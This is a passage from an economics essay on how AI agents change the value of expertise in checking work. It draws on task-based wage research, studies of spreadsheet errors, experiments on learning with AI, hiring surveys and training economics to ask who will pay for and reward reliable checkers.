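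In this example, removing easy tasks doesn't disqualify anyone, because the hardest task stays the same. Fewer people qualify if the job also gains harder tasks. Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, then looked at pay and employment in 303 occupations. Where the remaining work required more expertise than before, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to the rest of the economy. Where it required less, the reverse happened. Occupations that gained tasks of any kind also tended to grow.

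The study measured the expertise a task requires by the rare, field-specific words in its description. This measure predicts pay across occupations, but it could miss the kind of expertise that matters in directing AI. For example, "decide whether the result is right" contains no rare words, although it may be the hardest part of the accountant's job.

Another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks is that firms needed only so much bookkeeping, and software let fewer people do it. Suppose each clerk can keep twice as many sets of books, and the price of bookkeeping halves. If ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, customers will buy 2^ε times as much bookkeeping, and firms will need 2^(ε − 1) times as many clerks. They will need 41% more clerks if ε is 1.5 and 29% fewer if it is 0.5. Autor and Thompson assume that ε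 is above 1, so rising productivity alone can't shrink an occupation in their model, but they acknowledge that limited demand is a plausible explanation.

Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If an office employs five clerks at $10 an hour and five at $16, the average is $13. If three of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises to $14.29.

There is a different reason to doubt the example of the inventory clerks. In the Census Bureau's tables, their number fell from 532,000 in 1983 to 460,000 in 2000, while computers were spreading through offices and warehouses. Most of the increase by 2018 must therefore have come after 2000, or from changes in how the statistics group jobs. The growth of online shopping could have created many stockroom jobs even if the work had needed as much expertise as before. The pattern across 303 occupations is better evidence for the rule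 than either pair of numbers.

### What the rule implies for directing and checking AI

Under the rule, either outcome is possible for people who direct and check AI, depending on which tasks they keep. Suppose an agent matches the ledgers and drafts the report, while the accountant investigates unexplained differences, designs the tests and decides which debts to write off. The job has lost its easier tasks, so the accountant's pay should rise. Junior accountants would find it harder to enter the profession, because the work they used to start with is gone.

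A better agent might also explain the differences and recommend which debts to write off. Someone would still have to compare a few totals and press "approve", but most office workers could do that. If the firm considered this check enough, more people could do the job, so it should pay less. Both jobs involve "checking AI", so knowing that a job requires this skill is little help in predicting its pay.

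The same coding agent can have opposite effects in different professions. For many programmers, writing code was the expert task that kept other people out. Anthropic's finding that people from other occupations succeed with Claude Code almost as often as software workers suggests that this barrier is weakening. For accountants, the agent takes over programming that was never the expert part of their job. But programmers who mainly design large systems may, like accountants, be losing only their easier tasks.

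A firm can also divide a job's remaining tasks among workers, although Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must perform every task a machine doesn't do. The firm might give the quick comparisons to junior staff and only the difficult cases to one experienced accountant. The junior checkers would then earn little and the accountant might earn a lot, even though both verify the same agent's work.

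Early reports from accounting look more like the first outcome. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found that accountants using generative AI could support more clients and close the books faster (described in Murray 2025). UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* reports that companies are hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work and more to automate it, though AI roles make up less than 3% of accounting job postings. Neither finding shows what firms pay for skill with AI.

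### How often spreadsheets are wrong

A spreadsheet program adds correctly, but the person using it can write the wrong formula or leave out a cost. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent decades collecting evidence on how often this happens. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, summarises 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got an average of 3.9% of the cells wrong. People make mistakes at a similar rate when they write computer code.

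A small error rate matters because most cells feed into others. If each cell has a 3.9% chance of being wrong and mistakes are independent, a final figure that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance (1 − 0.961²⁵) of relying on at least one wrong cell. With 100 cells, the chance is 98%.

Real spreadsheets seem to be about as bad. Panko lists inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using, and 94% of them had errors. Commercial firms did most of the inspections and spent days on each spreadsheet. In two of these studies, by the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, 91% of the spreadsheets had serious errors, which Coopers & Lybrand defined as being off by at least 5%.

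Other audits give much lower figures. A 1992 tax audit cited in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reported errors in only 11% of 273 spreadsheets, but it counted only errors large enough to require more tax. Louise Pryor notes that samples may be biased in either direction, because firms might choose the spreadsheets they had built most carefully or the ones they trusted least. The 94% figure is therefore a poor estimate for spreadsheets in general. The laboratory studies avoid this problem because researchers knew the right answers, but most participants were students.

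Practice may not reduce spreadsheet errors much. In one experiment, errors appeared in 35% of the spreadsheets built by undergraduates, 35% of those built by business students with little experience, and 24% of those built by business students with at least 250 hours of experience. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

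Most of these errors do no great harm, but some are expensive. Goldstein reports that a trader at J.P. Morgan lost $6 billion partly because of a simple mistake in a spreadsheet formula that people relied on to judge the risk of the trades.

### Why people trusted their spreadsheets

People who build spreadsheets are usually confident that they work. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes an experiment in which business students forecast a company's income for two years, then estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. Students working alone estimated an 18% chance on average, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko told a class the results and asked who thought they had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

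Groups of three put their chance of a mistake at 13%, but 27% of them made one. That is much lower than the 64% expected if three people worked separately, each with an 86% chance of being wrong, and the group always recognised a right answer. The students must have caught one another's mistakes as they worked. But the result comes from only 15 groups, and an earlier experiment found a much smaller benefit, with 64% of groups of four making errors compared with 79% of individuals.

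Panko thinks ordinary work reinforces this overconfidence. People who skip testing finish sooner and rarely hear about the errors they missed. Those who happen to catch a few mistakes conclude that they are good at catching them. Many also glance over the results to see whether they look reasonable, which Panko compares to treating a cold with whiskey because it is popular but doesn't work.

Experience makes people better judges of their own accuracy only if they find out when they were wrong. Expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and analyse it, have a realistic idea of how often they are right. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to study them, and their judgement about the game is no more realistic than anyone else's. An accountant who approves an agent's reconciliations every month without hearing about the errors is like the dealer. Panko also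 tried telling people how many of their predecessors had got the same task wrong, with modest success.

### How well people find the errors

Finding errors in a spreadsheet is harder than it seems. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, which they examined alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups found no new errors when they met; they only combined what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had spotted.

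If the three members had missed errors independently, their combined lists would have covered 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). They covered less because some errors are hard for everyone to find. For the same reason, extra AI reviewers add little when they tend to miss the same errors. In another study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than one in ten found each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to find, both in spreadsheets and in an AI agent's work.

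Experience made inspectors faster in one study but didn't help them find more errors. If a veteran catches no more than a newcomer, an employer has little reason to pay a premium for an expert checker and would do better to hire three newcomers and combine their lists. But such experiments tend to use small spreadsheets that require little specialised knowledge. An experienced tax adviser might find many more errors than a newcomer in a real tax calculation, where the formulas could be consistent with one another and still break a tax rule.

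### Whether checking became a profession

Software companies responded to similar error rates by testing far more. In a study of 84 projects that Panko cites, testing took between 27% and 34% of development resources. Microsoft's teams reportedly spent 40% to 60% of their working time on it. Programmers also learned to inspect code in teams, because one person typically catches only 20% to 40% of the errors. They stop after about an hour, when attention fades, and cover roughly 100 lines in that time.

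Spreadsheets never acquired anything comparable. Some firms sell inspections, and by 2000 a European group devoted to spreadsheet risks was holding conferences, but Panko wrote in 2016 that every study since the 1980s had found detailed inspection to be rare. Checkers also lack the fame that an annual world championship gives to people who build financial models.

One reason is the time that checking takes. Researchers found 65,806 spreadsheets on departmental servers in two organisations, averaging more than 4,000 formulas each. Commercial inspectors take roughly a week per spreadsheet, so one person would need about 1,300 years to check them all. An organisation could inspect only the important ones, but it would first have to identify them. Robin Stewart's *Spreadsheet Errors* quotes Panko's account of a corporate officer who accepted the error rates but considered full inspection impractical.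 Panko also mentions an unpublished study in which developers typically said it would be crazy to spend 20% to 40% of their time on testing.

Developers also skipped some easy safeguards. Users sometimes type a number over a formula by accident, which leaves an error for the next person who opens the spreadsheet. In one survey, about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets had this error. Locking the formula cells prevents it with very little effort, yet developers locked them in at most half of spreadsheets. So effort and expense can't be the whole explanation. People who are sure their spreadsheet is right have little reason to protect it or to pay someone to inspect it.

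This history counts against the idea that making work cheaper to do will by itself make the people who check it well paid. Spreadsheets produced far more calculations than anyone could check, just as Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to produce more work than people can check, and most organisations relied on the unchecked work. AI may turn out differently, because an agent's mistake can reach customers directly and insurers have begun to cover such mistakes. AI could also make inspection much cheaper by reading every formula in a workbook, which would help find errors but reduce the need for human inspectors.

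Checking did become common where other people's errors could lose the checker money. British tax inspectors examined spreadsheets that businesses submitted with their taxes, using software designed to find mistakes and fraud. The software looked for tricks such as a number entered as text and lined up with the rest of its column. The number looked normal on the screen, but the spreadsheet left it out of the total.

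## How the skill is learned and whether employers pay for it

Most accountants who can spot a faulty reconciliation learned how by reconciling ledgers themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job removes the practice its supervisor needs. She studied the case of industrial plants where computers handled routine control and people watched for faults. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of the time still relied on people who had learned on manual controls, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. A system that rarely needs human help may therefore need the most spending on training.

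People can lose skills they already have. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, a kind of growth, during colonoscopies. After they started using AI assistance, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the paper also cites a call centre where an AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, workers who had used it handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

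### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants used Python every week but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could consult a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the complete solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

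The programmers who used the chatbot scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The chatbot didn't reliably save time either, although four of the 26 people without it failed to finish the second task. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that matters most for checking an agent's work. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. This fits what *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues, that people build expertise through "productive struggle".

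What people asked the chatbot to do seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the chatbot | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
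| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. So people who used the chatbot to understand the code seem to have learned about as much as people who had no chatbot. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. Better programmers may have been more curious, and those who kept asking for fixes may already have been struggling.

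The experiment also gave people little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible, whereas a junior accountant expects to answer questions about the ledgers next month. But Shen and Tamkin think agents could harm learning more than a chatbot does, because people spend less time working out what to ask. Employers may also find it hard to make juniors practise without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of participants used AI when they weren't supposed to, and about a quarter of the no-AI group still did so after explicit warnings.

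Yao describes a trial in high-school mathematics that avoids the problem of people choosing their own approach. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher marks in practice but 17% lower marks in an exam without AI. Those with an AI tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, and they didn't lose marks in the exam. This is stronger evidence that the way an AI helps affects how much people learn.

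Some people learn more with AI. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes students who used AI to pull together legal materials and later did better at applying the rules without AI. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work. Students may have more time to practise reasoning when AI organises the material, but they have little to learn from if it also does the reasoning.

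### After months and years of use

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens to someone who uses AI every day. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* and gave a random group of them an AI drafting tool. Independent lawyers rated the drafts without knowing who had the tool. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that drafts by lawyers who had the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the tenth day and 0.38 by the ninetieth. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most.

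After 90 days, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI, which tested their ability to check work. Those who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better overall, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. The gain was mainly among senior lawyers, who did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors without the tool. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

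Three months with AI improved senior lawyers' unaided work, which is evidence against a simple reading of Bainbridge. Perhaps correcting the tool's drafts gave them extra practice at reviewing. The result for juniors is much less certain. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, points out that only 24 juniors did the review without AI, and only seven of them were in the comparison group. By a rough calculation, the margin of error when comparing seven people with 17 is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a large gain or a large loss. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage. Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven authors.

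Juniors may gain less because they can't tell which of the AI's suggestions are worth learning from. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers struggle to evaluate AI answers to unfamiliar questions, and that the problem is worst for juniors. Better drafts can hide this weakness from the juniors. *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

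Yao's own study covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and includes 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for signs of it in practice records: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries. Some users had reached the finals of two supervised international contests that ban AI.

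Among users who hadn't reached those finals, those with one standard deviation more of these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. For finalists, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Among finalists in the university contest who had started competing since AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the AI pattern tended to score higher, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise better over those who let it do their practice.

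The signs Yao looks for could also mean that someone is a good programmer, and they didn't increase sharply when the main AI tools came out. Codeforces ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided skill because the contests are unsupervised and people could use AI in them. Even if Yao is right, the qualifying rounds might have encouraged people to practise properly instead of just selecting those who already did. The difference matters to employers because a test that changes how people practise would be worth announcing years in advance.

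Ordinary usage records can't settle these questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show people using skills they already have much more clearly than people learning new ones. A company could see its accountants get better results with an agent every month and still not know whether they were becoming better accountants.

### How small differences in reliance could grow

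People who rely on AI get less practice, which could make them rely on it more. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A learner has a skill level θ between 0 and 1 and gives a share p of similar tasks to an AI, whose skill is θ_a. The two quantities change over time as follows:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

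dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from tasks done alone, and Δpθ represents skill lost by delegating. In the second, the learner delegates more if the AI's average error is lower than the learner's, (1 − θ)². Δ sets how fast unused skill fades, and κ sets how quickly the learner changes habits. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

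Suppose two junior accountants and their AI all have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2, the paper's default. One junior delegates 25% of tasks and the other 40%. The first junior's learning term is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the loss term is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, so skill rises. This junior soon does better than the AI, and so delegates less and learns faster. The second junior's learning term is 0.3 and the loss term is 0.4, so skill falls and the AI starts to look better. In the long run, the first junior approaches a skill of 1 and delegates almost nothing, while the second approaches 0 and delegates almost everything. With these numbers, the dividing line between the two outcomes is delegating one third of tasks at the start.

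A better AI lowers that line. If the AI's skill is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the first junior, who still starts at 0.5 and delegates 25%, gives the AI more tasks from the beginning and also ends up with almost no skill. Delegating may look like an improvement for a while. A learner at 0.4 who gives 30% of tasks to an AI at 0.5 immediately reduces the average error from 0.36 to 0.33. But the error eventually settles at 0.25, while practising alone would have reduced it almost to zero.

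A fixed rule removes the dividing line. If a firm requires every junior to do 75% of tasks alone, the model predicts that they will all end up with a skill of 0.6, wherever they start. If the firm requires only 60%, they will end up at about 0.43.

Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show a pattern, not to predict how anyone will develop. Its long-run outcomes are unrealistically extreme, and the main version assumes that people learn nothing from tasks they delegate, though the programmers who asked for explanations seem to contradict this. Huang and Vishnoi report that the same split appears in versions where people do learn from the AI. The model also assumes that learners respond only to how well they are doing now, whereas a junior who wants to qualify as an accountant may practise even when the AI is better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives some support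 to the idea that easy access matters. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

### Whether training in AI use works

Courses in using AI could teach people to keep practising and to check its output, but there is little evidence that the benefits last. The brief prompting lesson in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did not protect consultants from GPT-4's mistakes.

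Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, describes a more ambitious course, taught over 13 weeks at Lehigh University. Students learn to base their checks on how each tool tends to fail. They check every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, but only a quarter of the details that a specialised tool extracts from papers it can read. They must also be able to explain and defend every claim they submit, whether or not AI helped write it.

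The rule about checking a quarter of the details saves time but lets some mistakes through. If two of 40 extracted details are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss both 56% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for background reading but not for the figures that a medical recommendation depends on.

After the course, students were much more confident (by 1.45 standard deviations) that they could spot invented information. Gogovi is still working on a study of outcomes. Confidence is a poor substitute for measured outcomes, because people who build spreadsheets are also confident and most of them still make mistakes. A better test would be to give students documents with planted errors before the course, right after it and some months later.

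Ordinary marking may not detect what such courses teach. The Signal describes a trial at Bocconi University in Italy in which 1,053 first-year students analysed a business case. Access to ChatGPT raised their marks by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 2.09 without it. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their marks. If marks are given mainly for a polished standard answer, students will gain more marks from using the tool than from the training, even if the training makes them better at judging the tool's output.

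The patent trial is the best evidence that a benefit can last, because it tested people without AI after three months. But its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a study of how an AI tool affects lawyers' work, so the trial can't show whether lessons in directing or checking AI would have a lasting effect by themselves.

### What employers reward on a CV

Employers seem to value AI skills when they choose whom to interview. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), Stephany, Teutloff and Leone asked 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, to choose one candidate from each pair of invented CVs. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Adding AI skills to a CV raised the chance of an interview invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was weakest for graphic designers,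 because many recruiters for those jobs disliked the use of AI in creative work.

Candidates who merely said they had AI skills did almost as well as those with a certificate from a university or a technology company. For software engineers of about 60 competing against candidates of about 32, claiming AI skills without proof multiplied the odds of an invitation by 2.6, while certificates multiplied them by 1.8 to 2.1. Office assistants without a degree gained most from a university certificate, but the difference between that gain and the gain from a claim without proof was too small to be confident it was real.

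The CVs mentioned skills such as prompt engineering, automated reporting and the image generator Midjourney. A candidate could list all of these without ever having caught an AI's mistake, and recruiters may take them as a sign that someone is adaptable or keeps up with technology. The experiment measures an advantage over a rival who lists no AI skills, so that advantage could disappear as more people list them. The recruiters made these choices in August and September 2025, and they didn't set anyone's pay.

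### What the 62% premium measures

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on more than a billion job advertisements, reports that workers with AI skills command a 62% wage premium, up from 57% a year earlier. According to a note under the chart, PwC compared wages in advertisements that ask for AI skills with wages in all other advertisements in the same sector, which would mean comparing a technology company's machine-learning engineers with its receptionists. The main text, however, describes this as a comparison between similar roles.

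Such a comparison can produce a large premium even if AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay. Suppose engineers in a sector earn $150,000 and support staff earn $60,000, whether or not they have AI skills. Engineers hold 80% of the jobs that call for AI skills and 25% of the others. Average pay is then $132,000 in the first group and $82,500 in the second, a premium of 60%.

PwC's methodology appendix doesn't explain how the company calculated the premium, and it lacks the list of AI skills that PwC says it contains. The premium also varies so much, from 16% in government to 118% in consumer markets, that it probably reflects which jobs call for AI skills. For Britain, PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) puts it at 34.2%, up from 11% in 2024. The same skills are unlikely to have become three times as valuable so quickly, and employers may well have started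 to mention AI in advertisements for better-paid jobs.

Stephany and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that jobs asking for AI skills advertise about 20% higher pay than comparable jobs. This estimate is more plausible, but those employers may also be richer or want people who are better in other ways. "AI skills" can mean building AI systems as well as directing them, so even this figure is weak evidence of what an accountant would earn for checking an AI agent's work.

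PwC also applied Autor and Thompson's rule about which tasks a job loses. Advertised salaries rose by 37% between 2021 and 2025 in jobs where PwC judged that AI takes over the easier tasks, and by 26% in jobs where it judged that AI takes over the more expert ones. PwC puts software developers and finance managers in the second group. The difference fits the rule, but salaries in the two groups could have diverged for many other reasons.

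### Why reliable checking is hard to price

An employer can read a list of tools on a CV, but can rarely see how well someone checks work. Suppose two accountants each review 250 jobs a year, five of which contain a serious error. One accountant catches 80% of errors and the other 60%. Even if the firm discovered every missed error within the year, the better accountant would have a 36% chance of missing at least as many as the other. If the firm planted 40 errors in each accountant's work, the better one would catch more about 97% of the time. Without such a test, a firm might promote the accountant who approves reports fastest.

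AI also makes it harder to judge applicants by what they submit. Yao cites experiments in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening for jobs and start-up investments 4% to 9% less accurate. Siddiq and Zhang found that clients hiring freelancers now give more weight to price and less to credentials. Clients might reasonably do this if they think AI has made freelancers' work more alike, or they might do it because they can no longer tell who is good. In the second case, careful freelancers would have to compete on price with careless ones. Either way, freelancers may find it hard to charge for an extra hour of checking.

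People pay for evidence of skill when it is difficult to fake. Yao cites a 2013 study of open-source software in which programmers who had earned a higher rank through a merit-based system had wages up to 18% higher. A comparable test for directing and checking AI could have two parts. Candidates would first do some work without AI, to show that they know the subject. They would then review an agent's work that contains planted errors, because even an excellent accountant might approve whatever an agent produces.

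### Who would pay to train future checkers

Routine work used to pay for much of a junior's training. Suppose a junior accountant costs a firm $60,000 a year and does ledger reconciliations that the firm could outsource for $50,000. The firm is spending $10,000 a year to train a future checker. If an agent can do the same reconciliations for $2,000, the junior's work saves the firm only $2,000 and the training costs $58,000, even if the junior learns just as much. Catalini and colleagues worry about a missing junior loop, and this higher training cost gives firms a financial reason to let it develop.

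Since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, economists have distinguished between general training, which makes a worker more valuable to many employers, and firm-specific training, which is useful only to the firm that provides it. Suppose a $12,000 course makes an accountant worth $6,000 more a year. If the skill is general and other firms can recognise it, they will offer the accountant up to $6,000 more. The firm that paid for the course must match the offer or lose the accountant, so it gets nothing back. In Becker's theory, workers therefore pay for general training themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn. If the course covers only how one company keeps its ledgers, other firms won't pay extra for it. The company could raise the accountant's pay by $2,000 a year, keep the other $4,000, and recover its money in three years.

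Checking AI output takes both general and company-specific knowledge. Knowing how to test a script or where agents tend to fail is useful at almost any company, while knowing that a subsidiary enters invoices a day late is useful at only one. Becker's theory suggests that firms will readily teach the company-specific knowledge but leave workers to pay for learning the general kind.

But his argument assumes that other employers can recognise the general skill. In the 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that firms may pay for general training when they know more about their workers' abilities than their rivals do. Applied to checking, this gives three possibilities:

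| Who can tell how well someone checks | What happens to the person's pay | Who has a reason to pay for training |
|---|---|---|
| Every employer | Rises by about as much as the skill is worth | The worker |
| Only the current employer | Rises a little, because rivals don't compete for the skill | The employer |
| Nobody | Doesn't rise | Nobody, unless a law or a customer requires it |

Most offices are probably close to the last row, because they never test their reviewers. A firm that tests them with planted errors and keeps the results to itself moves to the middle row, where it can see whether training works and rivals can't easily identify its best checkers. Some large firms already pay for practice. The Signal mentions a tax simulator at KPMG and a redesigned audit training scheme at Deloitte, but says the only results published so far for such programmes are about whether people liked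 them.

A public exam would move checking to the top row. Good checkers could then earn more, so juniors would have a reason to pay for their own training, as many people do for professional qualifications. Employers would have less reason to pay, because other firms could recruit anyone who passed. Juniors without savings might be unable to afford the training, particularly if low-paid routine jobs no longer support them while they learn. A professional body could spread the cost by charging all its member firms, including those that prefer to hire people trained elsewhere.

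For now, most employers can manage without solving this problem. In PwC's survey, 49% of chief executives expected AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, but only 12% expected it to reduce senior hiring. PwC is more optimistic about juniors, because American entry-level advertisements grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025 in the AI-exposed jobs that had added at least ten traditionally senior skills, such as people management. That growth is partly a result of PwC's method, which counts a skill as new when the number of advertisements mentioning it rises from five or fewer to more than ten. An occupation that is posting more advertisements is more likely to cross that threshold anyway.

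Firms that stop training juniors can still hire people who learned to reconcile ledgers by hand. An accountant who is 40 in 2026 could keep checking agents' work into the 2050s, so a shortage might take decades to become obvious. An employer who expects AI to take over checking by 2030, as Patel's forecast implies, has even less reason to train someone who will need five years to become good at it. If that forecast is wrong, firms will have to compete for a shrinking group of experienced checkers while new ones spend years learning the work.
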